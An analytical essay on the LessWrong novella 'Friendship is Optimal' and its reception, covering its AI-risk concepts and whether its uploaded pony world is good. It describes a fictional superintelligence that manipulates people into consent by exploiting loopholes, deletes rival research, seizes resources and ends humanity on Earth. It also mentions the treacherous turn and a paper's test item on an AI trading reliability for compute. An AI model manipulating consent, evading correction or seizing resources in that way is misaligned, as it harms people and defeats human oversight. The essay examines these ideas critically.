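# How LessWrong readers judged "Friendship is Optimal": utopia or dystopia

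## The story and the rules CelestAI follows

*Friendship is Optimal* is a 2012 novella in which CelestAI, a superintelligent AI designed to run a My Little Pony online game, persuades almost everyone on Earth to give up their bodies and live as ponies in a virtual world. Readers disagree about whether that world is a utopia or a catastrophe.

*Friendship is Optimal* is a novella by iceman, a user of LessWrong, the discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. iceman announced it there as a story about an optimizer (a machine that pushes the world towards one goal) written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies." The setting comes from *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a Hasbro children's cartoon with an unexpected adult following, in which Princess Celestia rules Equestria, a land of talking ponies. According to the story's entry on TV Tropes,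 a fan-written wiki of storytelling devices, iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety. Some fans took the story for wish-fulfilment, according to the same entry, and needed someone to explain that it was supposed to be cosmic horror.

### From the game to the galaxies

According to the fan-written summary on TV Tropes, Hanna runs Hofvarpnir Studios and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. For an earlier game, *The Fall of Asgard*, she built an AI named Loki, which showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down. Hanna fears that somebody will soon build a badly designed AI that destroys humanity, and she wants a safe one running first. Hasbro wants to make money from the cartoon's new audience and is looking for a studio to write an official multiplayer game. Hofvarpnir wins the contract, partly because it is good at procedural generation,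 which is using software to produce a game's world instead of drawing it all by hand.

The game, *Equestria Online*, comes out in 2011. Hanna has given it an AI in the character of Princess Celestia, and readers call this AI CelestAI. She plays every pony that no human is playing and improvises their dialogue, though many players don't realise this at first.

CelestAI then invents uploading, which the story calls emigrating. She copies a person's mind into a computer, where it lives on as a pony. The process destroys the old body, so nobody can go back. CelestAI negotiates a deal with Hasbro to offer uploading. Lars, who works at Hofvarpnir, dislikes the deal but goes along with it for the money and the credit. People emigrate at walk-in sites called Equestria Experience centers, and many of the first to go are terminally ill. A girl named Rachel runs away from her abusive mother to a center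 and becomes a young pegasus named Almond Tart.

As more people leave, Earth gets harder to live on. Workers in essential but unsatisfying jobs emigrate, and Lars finds that his fortune buys less. Suicide bombers in Afghanistan attack the centers but don't stop the emigration. Hanna uploads too and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister in the cartoon. To prevent rivals, CelestAI breaks into the websites that host Hanna's research and deletes it. She also talks as many programmers as she can into emigrating if they know enough to build another AI.

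Within a few decades the human species is extinct on Earth. The last man alive dies still refusing to upload, and shortly afterwards CelestAI begins turning the planet into computer hardware, killing everything left on it. She then does the same to the rest of the solar system and the Milky Way. Her probes travel slower than light, so the other galaxies take a long time, but she is in no hurry. After hundreds of millions of years Equestria is still growing, and most of its inhabitants show no sign of boredom, which they can choose to have edited out of their minds. At the end of the story, she plans to use all the matter in the universe. Steven Bukal, a LessWrong reader who commented on the draft, wanted more closure and asked whether she would slow her servers down or hope for new physics when the matter runs out.

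### What a LessWrong reader already knew

The plot leans on ideas that were common currency on the site in 2012 and that iceman could expect a LessWrong reader to recognise.

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action it could take, the AI averages the numbers of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, and it chooses the action with the highest average. It would choose a certain 6 over an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5. The numbers usually depend on the actual state of the world, not on what the AI believes about it. Bukal made this point elsewhere on LessWrong about Clippy, the site's stock example of an AI that cares only about paperclips. Clippy's utility is the number of paperclips that exist, not the number it thinks exist.

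A utility function has no stopping point unless someone writes in a limit. The AI will take another planet for hardware if that would raise the total at all without reducing anything else the function measures. This is enough to explain why CelestAI expands into space. By the end of the story, she has enough hardware to run Equestria many times faster than real time.

LessWrong readers could explain how software for a pony game gets that far through the idea of self-improving AI. An AI that is good enough at programming can rewrite its own code, the better version can find further improvements, and the process may run much faster than people can react. A program meant to start this process was called a seed AI. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated the subject at length in a series of blog posts, later a book. Yudkowsky thought one project could pull ahead of the whole world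 in a short time, while Hanson expected many projects to share the gains and advance together. iceman's plot follows Yudkowsky's view. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal* on the forum of the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting, mentions other attempts at seed AI in the background, but none of them makes progress once CelestAI is running.

CelestAI's powers have limits. Hanna dreams that she will work out some new law of physics and instantly become omnipotent, then scolds herself for magical thinking. Bukal worried that readers from outside LessWrong would reach chapter 5 and wonder why Lars, or anyone, never tries to shut CelestAI down. Bukal had assumed that she made herself invincible to human technology before doing anything that would antagonise people. On this view, it is probably far too late to act by the time people notice a superintelligence doing something they want to stop.

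Complexity of value is the claim that what people care about has too many parts to fit into a line of instructions, and that leaving out one part can ruin the rest. Boredom was one of Yudkowsky's examples. An AI that shared every human value except the wish for variety might find the single best experience and replay it forever. LessWrong members used the name Friendly AI for a superintelligence whose goals really were good for humanity, and complexity of value was a large part of why they thought one would be hard to build.

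iceman puts a failure of this sort into the story. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that is about to release an artificial plague, one that would pull every human face into something like a smile. CelestAI destroys it. Hanna's own instruction avoids the mistake of naming a symptom of happiness, because it doesn't list human values at all. It points to whatever values each person has and leaves CelestAI to find out what they are, which she can do in full once she has the person's mind on her hardware. What the instruction does fix in advance is the part that Hasbro was paying for.

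### The goal and its limits

CelestAI's goal is to satisfy every human's own values, and she doesn't judge whether those values are good. Hasbro pitched the game as one that wasn't about killing everything in sight, but some players and uploaded people do just that because it satisfies them. A few residents ask to die, and she lets them when she is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

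CelestAI has to do all this "through friendship and ponies", which is why nobody can upload and stay in human shape. The rule also produces a running joke in which she has to stop and add the phrase to her own sentences.

Hanna also restricted what CelestAI can do. CelestAI can't upload a person without consent, and she can't coerce anyone into giving it. Once someone is in Equestria, she can alter their mind only if they want the change at a fundamental level and agree to it aloud or in writing. Lars, who becomes a pony named Hoppy Times, spends an unpleasant first month there before he asks her to make him enjoy being a pony, and she changes his brain so that he does. She must also tell the studio's staff only things she believes to be true.

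These rules apply to humans, as defined in CelestAI's programming. TV Tropes contributors infer from the story's events that an organism seems to count as human if its brain has a structure like ours, regardless of its body shape or ancestry. In a distant galaxy, CelestAI finds a six-limbed species that meets this definition. She remarks that most people wouldn't call them human, and persuades them to upload as well. Other intelligent species don't meet the definition, and she uses their worlds for hardware. She also creates ponies to keep uploaded people company, and according to TV Tropes, iceman has said outside the story that she values these ponies as much as humans.

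Together, these rules form a constrained maximisation problem, in which CelestAI must make one quantity as large as possible within certain limits. iceman gives no formula, so the following is a reconstruction.

Choose *a* from *A* to maximise Σ *S*(*h*, *a*), summed over every *h* in *H*.

Here *a* is a course of action, *H* is the set of everything that meets the definition of a human, and *S*(*h*, *a*) is how fully *h*'s values are satisfied if CelestAI does *a*. (Strictly, *S* should be expected satisfaction, since she can't be certain of the results.) *A* is the set of actions that her rules allow. These actions must work through friendship and ponies, and they can't upload anyone or alter anyone's mind without that person's consent.

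The sum is a guess, because TV Tropes describes CelestAI as pushing each individual towards the theoretical maximum of satisfaction but doesn't explain how she would trade one person's satisfaction against another's. She probably rarely has to, since she can build people worlds of their own. It is also unclear whether *H* includes only existing minds or also those she could create. If new ponies count as much as humans and the total matters, she has a reason to keep making them as long as she has spare hardware.

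Nothing outside *H* adds to the sum. A forest matters to CelestAI only if some human values it, and otherwise it is raw material. The last man on Earth was still in *H* and might have agreed to upload, which would explain why she leaves the planet intact until he dies.

The consent rules are separate from CelestAI's goal and only remove actions from *A*. She gets no extra credit for honouring a rule's purpose rather than barely complying with it, and she does keep to the exact wording while steering people towards consent.

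### David becomes Light Sparks

The story follows several people into Equestria, and the rules are easiest to see in David's path. The details here again come from TV Tropes.

David starts as an ordinary player. His friend James doubts that the game will be any good, since licensed games with short development times usually aren't. David's character is a unicorn that copies his speech and gestures, and the game lists him as "Unnamed Unicorn #14" until CelestAI gives him a pony name. He meets Butterscotch, a shy unicorn who is being bullied by another pony. David suggests that she block the bully and agrees to be her friend, and his kindness score goes up by two. At this stage, the friendship in "friendship and ponies" is between David and a character CelestAI plays.

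David is lonely and has had no luck with dating, and CelestAI uses this to persuade him to emigrate. His agreement satisfies the consent rule, and she uploads him as Light Sparks.

The upload alters his mind in some ways. He can move a pony's body as if he had done it for years, he knows the right social gestures, and ponies now look attractive to him. Without edits like these, life as a pony would presumably not be very satisfying. CelestAI tries to limit them, and sometimes changes the world to suit the person instead. For instance, ponies in Equestria are vegetarian, so she supplies plants that taste like meat for people who would miss it.

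Light Sparks has a horn, but CelestAI makes him learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values working things out from the beginning. An uploaded person who wanted to be a master magician on the first day might well become one.

Light Sparks lives in a shard, a region of Equestria that CelestAI designs, inhabitants included, around the human or humans who live in it. His shard has about twenty mares to every stallion. One of them is Butterscotch, whom CelestAI has made a separate mind by giving her a neural network of her own. She keeps most of her history, except the constant bullying that brought her and David together. The two become a couple. James has also emigrated, under the name Dark Roast, and runs a coffee shop that connects to Light Sparks's shard only some of the time.

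Residents of Equestria also earn badges for almost everything, along with points called bits, which give them something to boast about and encourage those who like to see a number go up. Light Sparks notices that an epiphany earned him four times as many bits as especially good sex, and wonders whether it made him four times as happy.

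## How the story spread, and its place beside HPMOR

### From shared draft to FIMFiction

iceman wrote *Friendship is Optimal* with LessWrong's help. The draft was an online document, and iceman posted a link to it on the site and asked readers to help improve it. Bukal's comments date from this stage. On 13 November 2012 iceman submitted the story to FIMFiction, the largest archive of My Little Pony fan fiction, and removed the link to the draft. The story went up the next day, and iceman released it in chunks. In the announcement on LessWrong, iceman thanked everyone there who had helped edit it.

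LessWrong and the pony fandom already overlapped a little. In one LessWrong thread about rationalist pony fiction, users discussed whether such a story should correct the cartoon's irrational parts or pass on its lessons about treating friends well. One user found both ideas too narrow and thought the story could teach newcomers "some really advanced LessWrong concepts." HPMOR, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, has a comic pony scene among its extras, which the essayist Gwern Branwen mentions in *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon.

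### A reasoning hero and a reasoning AI

Rationalist fiction took its shape from HPMOR, which Yudkowsky published in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. In this version of the Harry Potter story, Harry's aunt and her husband, an Oxford professor, raise him on science. At Hogwarts he runs experiments on magic and works out how to transform part of an object, which other wizards think impossible. Much later he uses this to defeat Voldemort, and by then an attentive reader has long had enough information to work out the solution. Other writers in the genre follow the same conventions. Magic or technology obeys rules that the characters can discover, the villains are clever too, and the author shows how characters think instead of just calling them smart. As in a classic detective story, the reader gets enough information to solve the problem before the hero does.

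TV Tropes classes *Friendship is Optimal* as a "rational story", and in most ways it fits. Hanna's instruction and restrictions are the rules, and a reader who takes them literally can predict much of the plot. The story also has small puzzles, such as the studio's name, Hofvarpnir. TV Tropes contributors noticed that the name belongs to a magical horse in Norse myth, so it refers to the only two games the studio ever made.

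But Friendship is Optimal has no character like Harry. Hanna makes her important decisions before the game comes out, Lars goes along for the money, and nobody outwits CelestAI. CelestAI does most of the serious reasoning, and readers mostly see it from outside, through the people she is persuading. HPMOR teaches by letting readers follow someone who is thinking well, while iceman's story gives them practice at predicting what a very capable machine will do from its goal.

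The two plots are similar at one point. Near the end of HPMOR, Voldemort forces Harry to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying the world, then orders his followers to kill him. Harry kills the followers, which the vow doesn't forbid. Hanna's consent rules leave a similar gap, but HPMOR's readers are on the side of the character who finds the gap.

HPMOR is also far longer, at 122 chapters and over 660,000 words. Yudkowsky wrote it to promote the rationalist community and the skills it tries to teach, and used it to raise money for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs courses based on his work. It reached people who had never heard of LessWrong. *The Atlantic* and *Vice* covered it, and in 2018 more than 7,000 people paid for a Russian printing, which grew from a planned 1,000 copies to about 21,000.

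Yudkowsky turned down a suggestion to take Harry Potter out of HPMOR and sell it, since many scenes only make sense against Rowling's originals. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's running record of iceman's comments, a user called ChristianKl similarly suggested that iceman strip out enough of *My Little Pony* to sell the story on Amazon. This would probably be easier than with HPMOR, because iceman hardly uses the cartoon's cast or plots. The plot needs some arbitrary requirement that a company wanted for commercial reasons, but it wouldn't have to be ponies.

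*Friendship is Optimal* seems to have spread less widely than HPMOR outside the LessWrong community, though it has lasted within it. LessWrong members read a lot of fan fiction, and around the start of 2013 somebody suggested giving it its own category in the site's monthly thread of media recommendations. Years later Aaron Gertler posted *My ratings and reviews of rationalist fiction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many of the same readers. The list reflects one enthusiast's taste and includes only stories Gertler thought good enough to recommend, in rough order of quality. HPMOR comes third of 17 long works and *Friendship is Optimal* seventh, ahead of *Unsong*, a well-known novel by the blogger Scott Alexander. The *Friendship is Optimal* spin-offs by other writers come second of 11 entries for shorter fiction, above three of Yudkowsky's stories.

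### Could it introduce newcomers to AI risk?

In 2013 a LessWrong user compiling engaging first introductions to AI risk asked for suggestions on a dozen questions that the list didn't yet cover well. One was what a fun future of growth between the stars might look like, and a commenter suggested *Friendship is Optimal*. The commenter wrote that iceman had intended the story as subtle horror, but that it was "almost right", so much so that the ponies seemed to be there just to explain why anyone would resist. The commenter thought the flaws in CelestAI's way of measuring people's values showed only on deeper analysis. The commenter recommended a different work for a separate question, which asked for horror stories about getting human values slightly wrong.

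The list needed futures that were inspiring or fun, and the compiler doubted that people who weren't fans of the cartoon would find this one so. The commenter thought they would miss less than the compiler expected, because the story has the same appeal as *The Sims* or *World of Warcraft*, and CelestAI has little in common with the cartoon's princess beyond control of a sun. The commenter also thought the ponies help, because they are strange enough to make the story somebody else's wish fulfilment, so a reader with no desire to be a pony can consider the offer without being tempted by it.

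Gwern's experience fits the commenter's view. When *Friendship is Optimal* appeared, Gwern had watched two episodes of the cartoon, wasn't especially impressed, and took another five years to watch the rest. *MLP* still describes the story as perhaps the most unexpected pony fan fiction of the time, and one that divided its readers. But Gwern was already familiar with LessWrong's ideas, so this doesn't settle how the story would affect the list's intended readers. The commenter admitted that the whole text was too long for the purpose and suggested using chapter 6 alone.

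The compiler also wanted a story that would make people picture an AI takeover as "something fast and brutal." iceman's novella is a poor fit for that, since the takeover lasts decades and almost everyone agrees to it. The same commenter thought it was a mistake to open with speed anyway, because a newcomer can see the danger by understanding just two claims, that somebody may build a strong AI and that a strong AI may be destructive. The claim that a strong AI would improve itself explosively is one more strange idea to accept, even if it is almost certainly true, and it can wait. The commenter added that an AI only several dozen times smarter than humans could probably still handle corporate red tape or manipulate a team of researchers.

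CelestAI makes much of her early progress through persuasion. She negotiates with Hasbro, befriends lonely players and talks programmers into leaving. A reader who finds an AI that dismantles planets absurd could still take those chapters seriously, although even inventing uploading takes far more than persuasion.

iceman's intent is less certain than the commenter made it sound. Readers and wiki contributors call the story horror, but iceman's launch announcement describes an optimizer without giving a verdict. About a decade later, somebody on LessWrong proposed stopping AI romance companies from taking on new users, because AI partners might be bad for people. iceman replied, "Compared to what alternative?" and argued that things were already horrific for many men. In the story, David was lonely and unlucky in love before CelestAI gave him Butterscotch. The reply doesn't address whether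 the rest of CelestAI's conduct is acceptable, but it suggests that iceman doesn't regard an artificial partner as horrifying in itself.

### Readers answer with stories

Some readers responded with their own fiction. An author called Chatoyance began *Friendship is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens*, whose heroine, Síofra, has to decide about Equestria for herself. Chatoyance asked readers to check the title's Latin, and one of them had also been thinking of writing a spin-off until Chatoyance started this one. The Latin roughly means "heaven is terrifying", which is also the name of a fan song that TV Tropes contributors call eerie yet soothing.

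*Always Say No*, by Defoloce, is set after most people have emigrated and civilisation has all but collapsed. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI recruits Greg, a former US Army soldier, to reach people who are now willing to upload. Defoloce's story stays with Greg on the emptying Earth, while iceman's covers these decades quickly.

The story also had readers outside both fandoms. A post on the forum for the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting with self-improving AIs, recommends it as a perfect example of getting a godlike AI wrong by the tiniest amount.

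### Did fiction recruit people to AI worry?

TurnTrout and JDP remarked on Discord that a lot of writing about AI doom reads like good fan fiction, and that HPMOR and *Friendship is Optimal* had drawn in many of the people who worry about it, according to a 2023 report by the LessWrong user Noosphere89. Noosphere89 suspected that most people worried about AI doom had come through these stories, and argued that since fiction is no guide to reality, much of what LessWrong published on AI was essentially worthless.

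Other users objected. One called the claim about fiction's role "pretty clearly false". Another expected AI to go badly but had deliberately never read HPMOR, to avoid this kind of influence. Noosphere89 then made a weaker claim, that many LessWrong members had probably arrived through the two stories and that this had allowed low standards of discussion.

Nobody in the exchange had counted anyone. The weaker claim is plausible for HPMOR, because recruiting was part of its purpose. In 2012 James Miller, an economist who knew Yudkowsky and donated to his institute, called the book an "excellent marketing strategy" for views that would otherwise sound like pseudoscience. The claim is less plausible for *Friendship is Optimal*, because its first readers were already on LessWrong and helped to edit it. It may have won over some pony fans afterwards, but it's hard to tell how many.

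Even if both stories recruited thousands, the arguments needn't have come from fiction. The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, for instance, is older than either story. Somebody who first hears an argument in a novel can still check it. It is fair to complain, though, that a good story makes one sequence of events feel likelier than it is. A reader who has seen CelestAI win may forget how many assumptions iceman needed to make that happen.

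JDP's later essay *Varieties of Doom* still uses the story, but more modestly, as a worked example in an argument that doesn't depend on the plot being likely. The essay discusses the problem of living beside a being that is better than everyone at everything, when nobody has any reason to prefer a human's company to that being's. JDP cites CelestAI's made-to-order friends as one way to resolve this.

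### iceman's second thoughts

By 2023 iceman had become a critic of the theory behind the story, writing in a LessWrong post that real AI systems look nothing like CelestAI and that language models learn human values from text. In the story, CelestAI needed people's minds on her hardware to learn their values in full. If a language model can learn most of those values by reading, teaching human values to an AI is much easier than LessWrong members feared in 2012.

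iceman was blunter in the comments. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had expected AI to be built around an explicit utility function and to improve itself explosively, iceman wrote, and deep learning systems don't look as if they will do that. Nor does the usual method of training them look likely to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. iceman wanted LessWrong to adopt a norm from computer security, where people who report a flaw have to show a working attack. Intel took the Meltdown flaw in its processors seriously, on this account, because the researchers had a demonstration that read passwords out of another program.

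The norm has exceptions even in security. niplav, another user, pointed out that cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a machine that factored 15 into 3 × 5. Waiting for a working attack is a bad plan if the defence takes decades to prepare.

jimrandomh answered the point about explosive self-improvement. Nobody should have expected it before AI systems could develop their own code without close help from a skilled programmer, and in 2023 they couldn't. So its absence was no evidence against the theory. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it also gave the theory a few safe years in which nothing could count against it. Those years are running out. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so the next few years should be a much better test.

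The best reply to iceman on values is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. One LessWrong commenter wrote that a superintelligence will of course have a good model of human values, just as it will of chemistry, and that the worry was always that it wouldn't care. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the doctoral thesis of Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, makes the same distinction. An AI may know exactly what its makers meant and still not do it, unless its own goal matches theirs.

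iceman's novella is a good illustration. CelestAI must have known how little Lars wanted to be a pony, but her goal ruled out giving him a human body.

For language models the line is less clear, because text can shape what they do as well as what they know. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), writing about AI can be self-fulfilling: models that learn from it can behave better or worse depending on its content. This partly supports iceman, but people have also written a great many stories about AI going wrong, and those could make models behave worse.

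Some of the paper's test questions also show why the matter is hard to settle, because a model that had only learned which answer people approve of could choose it as easily as a model that cared. In one question, the model is making decisions in which an error could threaten humanity's survival. It can either save computing power by letting its reliability fall from 99.999% to 99.99%, which means ten times as many errors, or refuse the change and raise the alarm.

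At least one LessWrong commenter has already tried writing for such readers. The commenter explains where to find *Friendship is Optimal*, recommends the cartoon's transcripts to anyone who "can't process videos yet", and predicts that more people would try to build CelestAI than a machine that makes paperclips.

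## Whether life in Equestria is good for those who live there

Most of CelestAI's residents seem to have a very good time, but readers disagree about whether they are well off. According to Gwern's *MLP*, readers split almost evenly between seeing the story as a utopia and as a particularly horrifying dystopia. The typical reaction was that Equestria would be hell but still "better than our world today."

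Whether life in Equestria is good is a separate question from how CelestAI gets people to agree to it, since a person can be tricked into a good life or freely choose a bad one.

### Pleasure, belief and the real thing

Wireheading means producing the feeling or signal of satisfaction directly, without the things the feeling is about. The word comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres, though a drug could do the same.

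Hanna told CelestAI to satisfy people's values and didn't mention happiness, so in principle the residents should get what they value, rather than just feel good or falsely believe they have it. For example, a mother who wants her son to come home safely from sea might feel just as happy if she took a pill that made her feel wonderful, or if a forged letter convinced her he was safe when he had drowned, but she gets what she wanted only if he comes home.

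The best-known argument that belief isn't enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine in which you float in a tank while scientists stimulate your brain to make you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, but once inside you don't know you are in the tank. Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse. They want to do things, not only to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and there is no answer to whether the body in the tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a reality made by people, with nothing deeper to find.

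Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), where he describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock said that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it.

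In a later LessWrong thread on the essay, one reader said that only happiness matters morally. Another asked whether it would then be good to develop dementia in five years if it made you slightly happier and nobody else less happy. The first reader replied that the idea of dementia was unpleasant, which could lead someone to refuse. That may explain the refusal, but if only happiness matters, refusing would still be a mistake. In an unrelated comment, Bukal distinguished more carefully between liking, wanting and approving, and expected to like wireheading but did not want it or approve of it.

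### Is Equestria wireheading?

The charge against Equestria can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. Wireheading includes any life in which people feel or believe that they have what they value, while the things themselves are missing.
2. People value things besides their own feelings and beliefs.
3. Equestria doesn't contain those things.

Someone could reject the broad definition of wireheading and use the word only for pleasure alone. Equestria would then not qualify, because Light Sparks spends much of his time on puzzles and conversation. But the broad definition also covers the experience machine, which resembles Equestria much more closely than an electrode does.

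The claim that people value more than their own feelings seems true of Light Sparks but less clearly true of Lars. As Hoppy Times, Lars spends most of his time drinking and having sex, in a shard with nearly a hundred mares to every stallion, according to TV Tropes. If pleasure is all he wants, Equestria gives him what he actually values.

Most of the argument depends on what Equestria contains. Light Sparks arrives without knowing the rules of magic there, and he works them out. The solution to his magic puzzle refers to the Konami Code, a sequence of button presses that unlocks extras in old video games. CelestAI no doubt planted it for him, but he still solved the puzzle, just as people really finish crosswords that somebody else wrote. Nozick's scientists could give him the thrill of solving it without the reasoning. In Equestria he does the reasoning himself and presumably gets better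 at it, so he really does something and really is a certain kind of person.

Scientific discovery is harder for CelestAI to provide. Residents can learn things that are new to them, but CelestAI either knows those things already or could find them out sooner. A scientist who loves understanding things can still learn as much as they like, but one who wants to be the first to know something, or to cure somebody who would otherwise have died, would have a harder time getting what they want.

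The argument that life in Equestria is wireheading is strongest for values about the outside world. CelestAI dismantles planets with intelligent life on them, and TV Tropes contributors doubt that anyone in Equestria will ever realise. Many of the billions who uploaded must have cared about whales, or would be appalled by the death of a civilisation. iceman's plot allows two explanations of how CelestAI treats such values. She may count them as satisfied whenever the person believes they are, which would make Equestria an experience machine for every value about the world outside it. Or she may count the real loss but judge that the extra hardware does her residents more good. Either way, a resident who cares about whales and thinks they are fine is like the mother with the forged letter.

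People in Equestria get real puzzles and achievements, but also false comfort about almost everything outside it. How bad that is depends on how much of a person's life was about the outside world.

### Challenge and novelty

Even real satisfaction might not make a life good. Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's attempt to describe a life worth having once technology can supply nearly anything. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of Yudkowsky's essays, presents it as the search for our ideal vision of the future and connects it with older questions, such as whether pleasure is enough. Yudkowsky published the Fun Theory essays well before iceman wrote the novella, so applying them to Equestria is an inference, not his verdict.

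Recoiling from the idea of having hooves is a weak objection to life in Equestria, because it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with having them. Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a successful future would shock people from the present if they arrived without time to adapt. In *Building Weirdtopia*, he points out that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral views people started with. Karnofsky explains in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that descriptions of utopia also tend to sound dull, uniform and alien. CelestAI designs different worlds for different residents, which is a decent answer to the dullness and uniformity.

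Yudkowsky argues that a good future should have better problems, not just fewer. By that standard, Light Sparks is the best evidence for Equestria, because CelestAI made him learn magic when she could have just given it to him. The stakes are low, since a pony that "dies" goes to hospital in some pain and comes out again, but CelestAI can probably adjust them too. *Caelum Est Conterrens*, by Chatoyance, gives the game a pause button. One reader guessed that their own copy wouldn't have one, because they enjoyed the danger and the search for a safe place to stop.

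CelestAI doesn't judge values, so she gives challenges only to people who want them and gives the others drink. The cartoon's writers expect more of their ponies, and Gwern admires how the characters grow: Fluttershy learns to cope with her social anxiety and founds an animal refuge, and Rarity opens several shops. In the story, Hoppy Times achieves nothing comparable.

Yudkowsky illustrated the need for novelty with a scene from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which an uploaded man has rewired himself to love carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky didn't want this future, however much the carver enjoys it, because the carver would learn almost nothing from making another. Equestria has plenty of new things. CelestAI keeps a copy of all human art, and even space behaves oddly. Light Sparks reaches his apartment, high above the ground, by a short flight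 of stairs and a level hallway.

The danger is that residents can choose to have their boredom removed. Boredom would lead someone who carves table legs to learn something else, and without it they could be content carving table legs for the next hundred million years. Equestria probably passes the novelty test for residents who keep their boredom.

### Control over one's own life

Equestria does much worse on control. In "Amputation of Destiny", Yudkowsky discussed the Culture, the rich interstellar society of Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent Minds are in charge and humans live in comfort but aren't the main characters of their own civilisation. Yudkowsky thought this a real loss. He hoped to avoid it by building a superintelligence that wasn't a person, so that people wouldn't have to live in the shadow of someone far greater. CelestAI is almost the opposite, a ruler with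 a face, a throne and a great many lovers among her residents.

CelestAI also shapes what people think. Bukal liked how the story repeatedly shows that even after a casual talk with her, you probably leave in the state of mind she wanted. According to TV Tropes, she often lets people believe they are winning when they are doing what she planned. Yudkowsky had written in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that it matters to him whether people reach an outcome by their own efforts, and that a puppet master could make an otherwise identical outcome worse even if nobody noticed.

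John David Pressman, who posts as JDP, discusses the story in *Varieties of Doom* (2025). Pressman sees the elaborate games of such a future largely as a distraction, which people play to avoid dwelling on having no independent destiny outside the AI's care.

Most people on Earth never steered history either, as a defender can point out. A medieval farmer was subject to a lord, a church and the weather. But nobody had designed the farmer's neighbours or planned their conversations, and the farmer sometimes did something no one had foreseen. Light Sparks may never do that again. If he doesn't mind, CelestAI has no reason to change it, so the way she measures success could miss this loss entirely.

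### Friends made to order

Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" tests the idea of made-to-order companions. A man wakes to find that an AI has made him young again, sent his wife to another world and given him a woman designed to suit him better. His wife gets a designed companion too. Yudkowsky meant this as a failure, but so many readers found it acceptable that he wondered how bad a utopia would have to be before people stopped defending it. One commenter asked whether as many women would be content with the wife's side of the story.

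In a companion essay, "Interpersonal Entanglement", Yudkowsky wrote that learning to live with people who have wants of their own is among the most complicated things anyone does. He thought life with a partner built to fit would be missing much of that complication. He would rather have men and women get better at making each other happy.

Butterscotch is a harder case than a mindless simulated character because, once David has uploaded, she has a mind of her own, so he isn't wrong to think that somebody loves him. JDP treats the created ponies as full people, with moral worth comparable to an uploaded human's, who exist only to play the right parts in somebody else's life. They also spare residents from living beside someone better than them at everything. JDP thinks most people would resent that, since they barely tolerate human geniuses. Among ordinary friends, a resident can forget that,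 on JDP's reading, everyone they meet is CelestAI in disguise.

Life in Equestria is mostly good for Light Sparks, who is no longer lonely. He has kept one friend whom nobody made for him, James, whose coffee shop still connects to his shard from time to time. But CelestAI decides when they meet, so James can't easily disappoint him or need him at a bad moment. Light Sparks also lost something when Butterscotch's past was edited, because she no longer has the history of constant bullying that made his help matter so much. They now remember the start of their friendship differently, and he may not know it.

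It is harder to say whether the arrangement is good for designed ponies such as Butterscotch. TV Tropes contributors say that a designed pony is perfectly happy and consents to everything, but that residents can use the ponies in their shard however they like, whether as partners or for little more than sex. The Eldraeverse post calls it "really horrifying" that a superintelligence would create minds as instruments for satisfying others without first checking whether the others' values are sane or ethical.

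The usual defence is that Butterscotch would otherwise not exist as a person, and she is glad that she does. This raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem. It's hard to say that an act harmed someone if the only alternative was that they never lived. But an act can be wrong without leaving anybody worse off. Parents who had a child purely to provide an older sibling with a servant, and raised the child to love serving, would have done something wrong even if the child was happy. Likewise, Butterscotch's consent is weak evidence because CelestAI wrote the desires that produce it.

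If CelestAI values created ponies as much as humans, as iceman has said, Butterscotch has more protection than the child. If she grew tired of Light Sparks and wanted to study magic on the other side of Equestria, CelestAI would have to give her wish as much weight as his. But CelestAI can avoid the conflict by designing a Butterscotch who never wants to leave. This would be much easier to defend if CelestAI made ponies with interests of their own and then introduced them to people they might like. A few of them would refuse, and Light Sparks would have to accept that.

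### Growing minds and repeating minds

*Caelum Est Conterrens* explores what a mind does with an endless life, which iceman's story mostly passes over. The story's description raises the question of whether its heroine Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game, can even hope to understand what emigrating means. Even the opening chapters made some readers uneasy. One found it unnerving that the game pronounced Síofra's name perfectly, though another thought games were supposed to work that way.

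A mind can either keep growing or stay roughly the same size and eventually repeat itself. A mind that can hold *N* bits has at most 2 to the power *N* possible states, so if it runs for long enough, it must return to one it has been in before. This limit is surprisingly far away. At a thousand moments a second, 500 million years contain about 16 billion billion moments. 64 bits are enough to give each moment a different state, and a human brain stores vastly more than that.

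The practical worry is therefore running out of room, not running out of states. Never repeating a state isn't enough to make a life good, since a clock that counts upwards never repeats either. A mind of fixed size has to forget something old to learn something new, and after enough time it will be learning things it has already forgotten, with the same delight as before. Some people may find this acceptable, since plenty of readers would love to read a favourite novel again for the first time. Yudkowsky's table-leg carver is a warning about where this might lead, but a million-year cycle with a civilisation's worth of art in it is much better than carving table legs.

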